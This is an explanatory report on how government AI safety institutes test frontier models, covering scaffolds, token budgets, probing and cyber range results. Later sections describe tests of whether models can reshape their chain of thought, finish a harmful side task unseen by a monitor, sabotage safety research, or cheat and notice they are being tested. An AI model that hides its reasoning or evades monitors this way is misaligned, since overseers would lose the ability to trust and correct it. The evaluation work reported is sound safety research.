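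US AISI tested models on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional hacking competitions. Each model got ten attempts at each challenge, and an attempt failed if the model produced 100 messages, each with one tool call, without submitting the answer. Commands timed out after three minutes. A complete test of one model took 400 attempts and up to 40,000 messages. The report gives no equivalent message limit for UK AISI's cyber tasks, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

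Evaluators can also use limits to elicit better performance from a model. In US AISI's machine-learning tasks for Sonnet, the submission tool returned an error until the agent had used a third of its messages, which encouraged the agent to keep improving its work.

Both institutes spent far less on each model than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks, and they acknowledge that the results may understate what a user with a larger budget could achieve. The error bars mainly reflect which tasks happened to be in the test, not the effect of a larger budget. In the o1 report, the institutes say that the bars also don't show how much scores might change with a different agent.

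### The fixed tasks

The main fixed tests of Sonnet were as follows. The last column gives results from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI.

| Test | Tasks | Sonnet's result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, cyber | 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private | Pass@10 of 90% at "technical non-expert" level and 36% at "cybersecurity apprentice" level |
| US AISI, cyber | 40 public challenges (Cybench) | Pass@10 of 32.5% |
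| US AISI, biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from the public LAB-Bench, some with tools | Weaker than human experts on three of five question sets, similar on one and slightly better on one |
| US AISI, AI development | 9 public tasks in improving a machine-learning model (MLAgentBench) | 57% on a scale from no improvement (0%) to the best human result (100%) |
| UK AISI, software and reasoning | 14 families of tasks, over half of them adapted from METR's | 66% on software engineering, 5% on machine learning and 47% on general reasoning |

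The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. A computer can score the result because the model either submits the right string or doesn't.

UK AISI's experts rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A technical non-expert is someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, and an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field. Sonnet solved about 26 of the 29 technical non-expert tasks and about five of the 14 apprentice tasks. Solving one more apprentice task would have raised its score at that level by seven percentage points. According to the report's results section, o1 solved 79% of the technical non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice tasks. The report's summary gives 46% for the apprentice tasks,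 but US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the shorter account for the public, also gives 36%.

US AISI published its Cybench results task by task, listing how long the first human team to solve each challenge took in competition. Neither Sonnet nor o1 solved any challenge that took the first team longer than 75 minutes. These details are much more informative than a percentage, and US AISI could publish them because the challenges were already public.

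Public tasks also come with data on how people performed, which helps testers judge their difficulty, but a model may have seen the solutions in training. UK AISI wrote or commissioned its private tasks partly to avoid this problem and partly to represent particular ways of misusing a model. It found slightly lower performance on the private tasks, which could be a sign of contamination. However, the two groups of tasks were small and differed in content, and the experts who rated their difficulty knew which tasks were public. UK AISI concluded only that contamination probably didn't explain its overall findings.

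Because 32 of UK AISI's 47 tasks were private, outsiders can't repeat those tests and have to trust the institute's scoring and difficulty ratings. US AISI also changed two public benchmarks, fixing bugs in some of the Cybench challenges and dropping four of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, so someone who runs the original versions may get somewhat different results.

The institutes also made opposite choices about how much to tell the model. UK AISI's standard prompt for its cyber tasks contained little more than the address of the hidden flag and a request to find it. If human competitors had received fuller instructions for a public task, UK AISI shortened them to match, to keep the task suitably hard. US AISI considerably expanded the instructions for the machine-learning tasks so that the agent wouldn't waste time finding out how the test would score its work.

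A short prompt makes a task harder by omitting clues to the solution, which is realistic because an attacker doesn't know in advance where a system's weakness is. But it may also leave the goal unclear, which is less realistic because attackers know what they want and can explain it. A prompt that stated the full goal but included no clues to the solution would be better for measuring risk.

### Human help on three failed tasks

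In automated tests the model works alone, but a real attacker would probably work with it. UK AISI therefore had a person work with Sonnet on three tasks it had failed, to find the minimum knowledge or work the person had to supply for the model to succeed.

UK AISI used hinting and trajectory intervention, a combination that it and US AISI call "task-based probing". In hinting, the tester puts part of the solution into the prompt. For example, if a model can't find and exploit a weakness unaided, the tester describes the weakness in detail and sees whether the model can exploit it. In trajectory intervention, the agent pauses at each step, and the tester approves its output, edits it, asks for another version or gives advice. A tester can use this to get a stuck agent past one obstacle and see whether it can complete the rest of the task.

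Sonnet made partial progress on all three tasks but completed none. On the hardest, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses but couldn't get through the central part of the task, even with hints. On another, it sometimes suggested the right weakness but couldn't produce a working attack, even when the tester supplied the correct strategy and an outline of the code. On the third, it explored the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task, but couldn't carry it out.

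Probing confirmed the automated failures and showed that the model was better at finding weaknesses and planning than at turning a plan into working code, which can't be seen from a score of zero out of ten. The failures with help are also stronger evidence of the model's limits than the automated ones, because the model had information that an attacker might lack. In the task where Sonnet first had to understand what the tester wanted, the short prompt may have contributed to the original failure, but removing that obstacle wasn't enough for Sonnet to succeed.

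UK AISI didn't find the minimum amount of help the model needed, because the model never succeeded. The test shows only that the model needed more help on each task than the tester gave. It is hard to judge how much help that was, because the report describes each outcome in a few sentences and doesn't give the wording of the hints, the number of sessions or the hours spent. Because these details are missing and two of the tasks were private, another team couldn't repeat this test, though it could adopt the two methods.

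Choosing failed tasks was sensible, because Sonnet had failed about a dozen tasks at the two lower levels, and some harder ones, and any of these might have succeeded with a little human help. By contrast, under the tier system that UK AISI was then piloting, deeper testing follows when quick automated tests produce worrying or surprising results, so an ability that the quick tests miss would not trigger it. UK AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how often this would happen. Probing a sample of failures is one way to find out, but three tasks were too few to estimate a rate.

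Probing failed tasks can't reveal abilities that the task set doesn't cover. UK AISI's two types of expert red-teaming differ on this point. Scenario-based probing examines whether a model can help with steps that the testers have defined in advance. Goal-based probing starts from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can get. The work on Sonnet was close to the first type, because the tester could improvise but had a fixed target. The EU Code's later requirement to look for unexpected behaviour calls for something more like the second.

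According to the o1 report, cyber specialists from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) read transcripts of the model's attempts at Cybench. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks, but the results section doesn't include those opinions. The report describes no task-based probing, and transcripts can show why an attempt failed but not what the model would have done with a hint.

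For one ability, UK AISI relied on earlier testing of o1-preview, a predecessor of o1. It judged that o1 probably had the same ability, since o1 had done better on related automated tasks. This inference is reasonable when time is short, but a direct test would have been better. UK AISI said it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time available, and that more elicitation and manual probing would have produced more useful results.

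### Too little access, or too little time?

In May 2024, before the joint tests began, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* objected that evaluators in government testing could usually only send prompts to a model through an online interface and couldn't examine its training data. It also warned that the version they tested might differ from the one released to the public.

The terms of access came from negotiations in 2023. TIME reports that the UK government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. The government agreed to test on the companies' own computers, and in return the companies gave assurances that they wouldn't log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The EU Code later set a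 similar rule for outside evaluators.

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a sharper version of the objection about UK AISI's earlier test of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. It argued that the institute seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access". The evidence was indirect: Anthropic hadn't said otherwise, and it had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by comparison, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post's main argument, which doesn't depend on that test, is that users have much more time than testers with shallow access and can draw on techniques invented later.

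Both institutes found in their safeguard tests that known techniques could get around the upgraded Sonnet's refusals. To grade answers in these tests, US AISI used a non-public version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which it called "helpful-only". But US AISI and UK AISI name the released version as the subject of their tests and don't say that they measured the helpful-only version's abilities. The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. Neither joint report describes any fine-tuning.

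UK AISI had said in October 2024 that independent testers need more than this. Its list included a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access to fine-tuning, and regular technical discussions with the developer's evaluation staff about what works on the model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about versions was relevant to o1. The tested model had trouble with tools, so a better-optimised version might score higher, and the institutes made no claims about any other version. OpenAI wrote in its system card, the document describing its own safety tests, that the institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model", but it didn't include their results.

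Time seems to have limited both tests more than access to the models did. Deeper access wouldn't have fixed the Python tool, and the institutes tried only one type of agent on the cyber tasks although others existed. They don't say how long their "limited period" of access was. They expected users to find more ways to improve the models' performance, and thought that a longer test with more resources and more agent designs would support firmer conclusions. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as in line with "current best practices" and the findings as preliminary. Both technical reports say that readers shouldn't treat the results as a judgement on whether a model is safe to release.

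UK AISI's tiers suggest what the institutes could have done with more time. UK AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Elicitation tailored to the model and some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, possibly with studies of how much the model helps people, can take several weeks. A short window therefore limits the open part of a test more than the fixed part, which staff can prepare in advance.

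In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators still often get days rather than weeks. They cite a later Claude model, which UK AISI had less than a week to test. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build scaffolds for the model or repeat failed tests, so elicitation can be shallow. The EU Code's example of 20 business days is slightly longer than that. Better access can partly compensate for a short testing period. For instance, testers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers can get precise results from fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators usually need more time to use additional forms of access, so a developer that grants deep access for only a week may still get a shallow test.

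## How far scores moved when the test set-up changed

The institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, first as the subject of the test they reported in November 2024 and then as a comparison for o1 in the test they reported in December. The two technical reports therefore give separate scores for the same model on many of the same tasks, about a month apart. Comparing them shows how much a published score can depend on the set-up, although this wasn't planned as an experiment and several things changed at once.

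### The same model on the same 40 challenges

US AISI and UK AISI tested Sonnet on Cybench, the public hacking challenges that US AISI used. Sonnet's average success rate per attempt (pass@1) was 26.5% in November and 29.8% in December. Its pass@10 rose from 32.5% to 35%, or from 13 challenges to 14. The standard errors are about 7 points, so someone comparing only the headline scores would conclude that nothing had changed.

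Single challenges moved much more. The table gives successes out of ten attempts on two of them.

| Model | back-to-the-past, November | back-to-the-past, December | skilift, November | skilift, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| o1-preview | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

On skilift, the upgraded Sonnet improved and the older one got slightly worse, which could easily be chance. On back-to-the-past, all four models improved, and their combined successes rose from 19 to 34 out of 40 attempts. If each model's chance of success had stayed the same, a rise this large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because back-to-the-past stands out among 40 challenges, and one of them had to show the largest change. Even so, something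 in the set-up had probably changed.

One possible cause is how the institutes accessed the model. They list the upgraded Sonnet under Anthropic's interface in November and Amazon's Bedrock service in December, and the November test used a pre-release version. Either difference might matter for that model, but neither can explain the changes for the other three, which have the same dated versions and access routes in both reports. The remaining possible causes are the agent, which staff had adapted to o1's trouble with tools, and the challenge itself, since US AISI fixed bugs in some challenges without listing them. The reports don't separate the effects of these causes.

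The 7-point standard error is also unsuitable for this comparison. The institutes calculated it from the spread of scores across challenges, so it estimates how much the average would change with a different set of 40 challenges, but both tests used the same 40. If the same agent repeated the same attempts, the average would probably move by only about one point, because on nearly every challenge Sonnet either succeeded every time or failed every time. A rise of 3.3 points is more than repetition would usually produce. The set-up probably had a small effect on the average, which the printed error bars are too wide to reveal.

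The November and December reports both give o1-preview an average of 25.8%. But its December successes on the eleven challenges that every model solved would alone bring its average across all 40 to 26%. Staff may have carried over November's figure by mistake, so averages are worth recalculating from the detailed results where possible.

### Ten points that amount to one task

UK AISI's score for Sonnet on "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks changed more, from 36% in November (five of 14 tasks) to 46% in December (six of 13). This 10-point rise is smaller than the standard error for a pass rate on so few tasks, which is about 14 points.

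The small number of tasks also makes it hard to say how o1 compared with Sonnet. The December report gives both 46% and 36% for o1. A score of 36% isn't possible with 13 tasks, because solving four would give 31% and solving five would give 38%, but it is the rate for five out of 14. Depending on which figure is right and how many tasks UK AISI counted, o1 either matched Sonnet or trailed it by about one task. When a test is this small, it helps to convert percentages back into numbers of tasks before drawing conclusions.

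### What extra attempts, messages and tools were worth

In November, Sonnet solved 26.5% of Cybench challenges with one attempt and 32.5% with ten. It succeeded on eight challenges in all ten attempts, on 27 in none, and on five in some, so the six-point gain came entirely from the five it solved only sometimes. If it had had a 26.5% chance on every challenge, it would have solved about 95% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.735^10).

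Ten failed attempts at a challenge don't show that the model can't solve it. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so for each of the 27 unsolved challenges, the test gives good evidence only that the success rate was below about a quarter.

Repeated attempts can help even when nobody can check the answers. In the biology part of the December test, US AISI gave o1 software tools, asked it each of 33 questions about DNA cloning 20 times, and took the most frequent answer. o1 matched human experts with this method but did worse than them with single answers. Because of the cost, US AISI didn't try this on the 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences.

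Message limits mattered less for Sonnet. Cutting its allowance on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1%, though a limit of 15 significantly lowered every model's score. US AISI and UK AISI suggested that allowing more than 100 messages might have only a modest effect. This was reasonable to infer from Sonnet's results, but it was a poor guide to the next model, o1, which was tested in December. o1 kept solving more challenges at message counts where the other models had largely levelled off, so the 100-message limit may have held it back.

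Token limits have since become a bigger problem. About 8% of the tasks in UK AISI's more recent cyber tests were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model the institute tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A larger allowance can also come with a hidden restriction. US AISI's machine-learning tests gave agents 60 messages in November and 100 in December, yet the upgraded Sonnet's average score fell from 57% to 49%. The December results table omits one of the nine tasks, but on the eight tasks in both tables, the upgraded Sonnet still fell from 58% to 49% and the older one from 44% to 30%.

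A new time limit is one plausible cause of the lower scores. In November, US AISI limited each command to ten minutes, so an attempt could last up to ten hours, although most finished within four. In December, it also limited the total running time of the tools to two hours per attempt. Training a machine-learning model is slow, and 40 extra messages don't help much if the agent runs out of time. US AISI also changed the rules on submitting work, and neither report includes a test of which change lowered the scores.

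On the DNA and protein sequence questions, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts when it had a Python interpreter with biology software, and significantly worse than they did without it. The experts were allowed to use tools, so testing the model without tools was unfair as well as unrealistic. On the cloning questions, the same tools had no clear effect on Sonnet's score. US AISI and UK AISI show the size of these effects only in charts, which makes the effects hard to compare with later work.

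Question format can also raise a score. For the o1 test, US AISI rewrote 200 of the multiple-choice sequence questions as open-ended ones, in five groups of 40. The models generally did worse on the open-ended versions, except in one group. This suggests that some of their multiple-choice success came from eliminating wrong options. Strict marking may also have lowered the open-ended scores, since o1 lost credit for answers such as 380 where the key gave 379. A lower bound on ability should therefore come from a format that doesn't supply the answer.

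US AISI and UK AISI describe the faults in o1's tool calls and the fixes, but give no scores from before and after, so the effect of the repairs is unknown. UK AISI also didn't say how much its repairs to Sonnet's cyber tests had helped. One result suggests that o1 still had trouble with tools after the repairs. On Bugged Tools, a set of tasks in which the tools themselves may malfunction, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and its predecessor o1-preview in 73%. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at reasoning about a faulty tool, so the difference more likely reflects its general difficulty with calling tools, though the institutes don't give a cause.

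### Why a cautious test makes an unfair comparison

The institutes had tuned their November agents to Sonnet as a conservative way to judge its risk, and the earlier notation shows why this is cautious. Let n be the new model, o an older one, e_n the set-up tuned to the new model, and e_o the set-up that works best for the older one. The test measures this gap:

S(n, e_n) − S(o, e_n)

A fair comparison would let each model use the set-up that suits it:

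S(n, e_n) − S(o, e_o)

The older model does at least as well in its own best set-up as in the new model's, so S(o, e_o) ≥ S(o, e_n), and the measured gap is at least as large as the fair one. If the new model shows no worrying lead even with this advantage, testers can be somewhat reassured that it adds little to what people can already do. This happened on Cybench in November, where Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges and the best of the other models solved 35%. A large lead would have been harder to interpret, because part of it might have come from the agent.

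The argument fails if the tuning favours the older model. UK AISI had checked its December software agent on Sonnet and GPT-4o. On software engineering, o1 scored 50% and Sonnet 67%. As the newer model, o1 may have been at a disadvantage, so the gap could hide an increase in risk. The December result can't be assumed to be cautious just because the November comparison was.

The printed error bars don't account for any of this. The institutes used one agent throughout and calculated the bars from the differences between tasks, so the bars don't show what a different agent would have scored. Adding tasks would shorten the bars and make the result look more certain, but it wouldn't change the effect of choosing that agent.

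Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put this into a formula. They measure how reliably a test ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MA/a + V_r/(t × a))

Here t is the number of tasks and a is the number of scaffolds. V_M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT reflects how much models differ in which tasks they are good at, V_MA reflects how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and V_r is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks V_MT/t and V_r/(t × a) towards zero but doesn't change V_MA/a. Only adding scaffolds can reduce that term, and most government tests of this kind have used one scaffold.

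Hardy and colleagues applied this to public results from agent benchmarks. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, were highly reliable, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised those figures by at most about 0.10. They also found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, much as the result on the back-to-the-past task changed in 2024 while the average hardly did. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold doesn't affect which tasks a model can solve.

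Government testers have begun to vary the set-up deliberately. In a joint exercise, participants from eight countries and the European Commission focused more on methods than on the models' scores (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). UK AISI led the cyber part, which included an analysis of different prompts.

### Controlled studies on newer models

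The 3.3-point change on Cybench comes from comparing a small part of the range of possible set-ups, since both of the 2024 agents used the same basic loop of acting and reading the result. It shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much elicitation can change scores. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62% with a lot on SWE-bench Verified, a different test that involves repairing real software faults.

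*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites that result and looks for similar effects in newer models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds, giving each combination three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a basic loop and 84% with a scaffold that had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

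The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that hit a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The basic loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and improved Opus's results by similar amounts, so the tools may account for much of the gain. The source of the gain hardly matters to someone trying to elicit a model's full ability, since better tools count as elicitation too, but it does matter when deciding what to change. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes, and the gaps could differ with reasoning on.

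On the harder questions, Opus gained the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The best scaffold also varied by model, so an evaluator can't assume that a scaffold that works well for one model will work for another. A scaffold that planned the whole task before acting gave GPT-5.5 its best score on the easier questions, 85%, but left the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 23%, about half its best score.

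Effects on coding tasks tend to be smaller. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explain 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. A small share of variance can still reflect a modest difference in success rates. If about half of all runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to typical differences of nearly 3 percentage points between scaffolds, compared with about 8 between models. One of the three models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the others.

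A change of scaffold can also matter to an attacker when it barely changes the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), two models attempted 50 tasks with three scaffolds. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. An attacker on a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the scaffold that used the fewest tokens, which would substantially raise the chance of success on tasks that the model solves only occasionally. A test that gives every scaffold the same number of attempts would miss this advantage.

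In small studies, the scaffold's effect is hard to distinguish from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold changed one model's result by up to four tasks, but each combination of model and scaffold was tried only once, and random variation between attempts could account for about two tasks. The direction of the effect is more informative than its exact size, because the same scaffold was the worst for all three models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark, so the choice of scaffold can determine which model appears more dangerous even where the average effect is small.

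How much scores rise with more computing time depends largely on the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues compared the typical budgets in published tests with much larger ones. Raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. However, the study used only 12 of the FrontierMath problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On two software benchmarks, the extra budget added at most 1.3 points.

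UK AISI's plain-language account of the same research gives a gain of about 25% on those software benchmarks. The two figures are compatible because they start from different token budgets. UK AISI counted the gain from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while McFadyen and colleagues started from the upper end of the published range, about 7 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other. Most of the improvement had already occurred below those budgets. An evaluator who reads that extra computing time "adds little" should check the starting budget, because a test with a smaller one could still be missing most of the gain.

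## UK testing in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI now runs its cyber tests at several computing budgets and reports how the score rises with the budget. Since 2025 it has also tested how models behave when they have a chance to misbehave, which requires different elicitation from a test of ability. The institute publishes some of the results itself, and Anthropic includes others in its system cards in the institute's own words. Four tests from 2026 range from almost entirely fixed to almost entirely open.

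| Test | Model and access | Fixed part | Open part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack (April) | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners | A simulated 32-step attack, ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each | No expert probing reported |
| Sabotage of safety research (April) | Pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, plus Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 297 written scenarios, and records of half-finished sabotage for the model to continue | Simulated working sessions that develop differently in each run |
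| Control of reasoning (June) | A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5, with its full chain of thought | Published tests on three sets of exam-style questions | A search for a better prompt |
| Cyber safeguards (June) | The launch version of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5; a few hours, then about two days | None reported | Experts and automated tools looking for ways around the safeguards |

### A network attack scored against its token budget

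In The Last Ones, the simulated network attack mentioned earlier, the model starts inside a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's score was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to keep rising beyond that.

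The 22 steps are therefore a lower bound on what the model could do in this network with a larger token budget. The result may still overstate the danger to a real company, because the simulation has no defenders or defensive software and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. A larger token budget would not address these limitations. UK AISI says it can't tell from this test whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

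An abstract of the institute's research on these simulations, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of computing power, with no plateau. If S(t) is the score after t tokens, this means roughly

S(t) = a + b × log₂(t)

so that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount, b. UK AISI found a similar pattern in its shorter cyber tasks. Its estimate that a model might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million covers about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 percentage points for each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The pattern has to break down eventually, since no score can pass 100%, but testers can run out of money long before it does.

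A month after the first test, the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase on The Last Ones from three successes in ten to six could easily be luck, because a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time if both checkpoints were equally capable.

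McFadyen and colleagues included the newer checkpoint in their study and found that its curve on The Last Ones had levelled off before 100 million tokens. They measured the slope at the end of the curve as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where y is the average score and cap is the token limit. They counted a curve as nearly flat if g was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a strict standard on this task. They had five runs of 32 steps, so a single extra step in a single run would have added 0.6 points and pushed g to about 2. For the curve to count as flat, none of the five runs can have completed a new step between 50 and 100 million tokens.

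The newer checkpoint's curve may have flattened partly because the test was too short. A run that completes all 32 steps can't score any higher, so the flattening doesn't establish the checkpoint's maximum ability. The average was high but below the maximum, so at least one run also got stuck. Three of the five models in this part of the study were still improving at the limit. The other model that had levelled off was the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, which had a low score and probably couldn't get any further.

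By June, when the institute tested Mythos 5, it had built a harder simulation called Doing Life, with antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences. The furthest any model has got is step 21 of 23. According to UK AISI's summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, higher token limits would probably improve the results. On The Last Ones, Mythos 5 matched the newer Mythos Preview, succeeding in six of ten attempts.

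### Why the institute still uses a low token cap

UK AISI also maintains a long-running measure of progress in which models are capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. This measure, a time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The institute knows that the cap holds models back but keeps it so that new results remain comparable with old ones. It has also said that success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a time horizon (ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*). AISI reports that even with the cap, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks in the set, which would take a person up to 12 hours.

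UK AISI found that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it exceeds the length of the longest task and so depends on the fitted curve. Among models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. Results at the lower cap alone would therefore underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

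Longer tasks need larger token budgets. Across UK AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on work that takes an hour, and billions on work that takes weeks. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for judging danger.

For the hardest tasks, the institute now uses very large budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Irregular, its partner in the earlier research, suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is very high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already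 gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost. It is less suitable for finding the most that a model can do, since an attacker who needs only one success might pay more than the lowest rate.

### How a better prompt changed a published test

Developers read models' chains of thought for signs of bad intentions. If a model can change its written reasoning on request, that reasoning is less reliable as evidence. In June 2026, UK AISI tested this ability in Mythos 5 with a method published by Chen and colleagues. The model answers hard questions while following a simple instruction about its reasoning, such as not using a particular word. The score is the share of responses in which the model obeys, so a higher score means its reasoning is less reliable evidence.

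Mythos 5 followed the instruction 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. The institute ran all three at maximum reasoning effort and found that an optimised prompt gave much stronger results than the published one for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but not for Mythos Preview. The published prompt had therefore made Mythos 5 look further behind Mythos Preview than it was.

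Anthropic had used the published prompt to test Opus 4.8, and repeating that test would have repeated the underestimate. UK AISI warned Anthropic that results on this test depend heavily on the prompt and gave it the better one. When Anthropic reran the test with that prompt, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview and well above Opus 4.8. At high reasoning effort, the new prompt improved Mythos 5's score more than any other tested model's.

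This is a good way to combine open-ended and fixed testing. Finding the prompt was open-ended work, but once UK AISI had it, a second team could use it in a fixed test and check the result. The 2024 joint tests used separate practice tasks so that tuning the prompt wouldn't inflate the score. UK AISI didn't report in its summary whether the June test also used them.

UK AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing. Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own two tests of this ability, Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thinks is most likely because the tasks and monitors were different. UK AISI lists limited elicitation of both the model and the monitors among the weaknesses of its test. Too little elicitation of the model makes it look safer than it is, while a poorly designed monitor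 makes it look too dangerous.

In a third test, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 impossible tasks to see whether the model would cheat or deceive. The institute drew no conclusion because it had too little time and was concerned the model had detected that it was being tested.

### An AI auditor that others can rerun

Testers measure a model's ability by looking for the best result they can get. A test of behaviour instead estimates how often the model would do something in ordinary use without being pushed to, and testers who push too hard can cause the behaviour themselves.

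UK AISI's tests of behaviour use an automated auditor, an AI model that runs the test on another model, the target. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe an early version, which the institute used on GPT-5 and three Claude models. They built it on Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic. A test runs as follows:

1. The testers write a scenario. The target is a research assistant inside an AI company, and its task is to change, improve or monitor the behaviour of an AI model.
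2. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results when the target uses a tool, such as the contents of a file.
3. If the target refuses or mentions that it might be in a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
4. A grading model looks for sabotage in the record, and people check what it flags.

Each scenario combines four elements: the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the research would alter the target itself, and whether a user takes part. The testers can change one element while keeping the others fixed, for example to find out whether a model behaves differently when the research could lead to its replacement.

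The auditor makes open probing partly repeatable. Testers can save the scenario, auditor model, instructions and grader that its search depends on and reuse them on next year's model, which they can't do with an expert's improvised search. The conversations will still differ because each model's replies vary and affect what the other says next. But over a few hundred runs, another team using the same materials should find similar rates.

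That also lets testers compare models from different developers. In 2026, UK AISI and Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, ran the same 173 starting instructions on Mythos 5 and on competitors' models. They used two auditor models and three graders, which reduced the influence of any single model's quirks.

Repeating the search also repeats its blind spots, because the auditor model explores what its instructions suggest and may overlook something a specialist would find odd. The results depend on which model does the auditing. Souly and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, while the later Petri runs used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a change in the results over time could come from the change of auditor.

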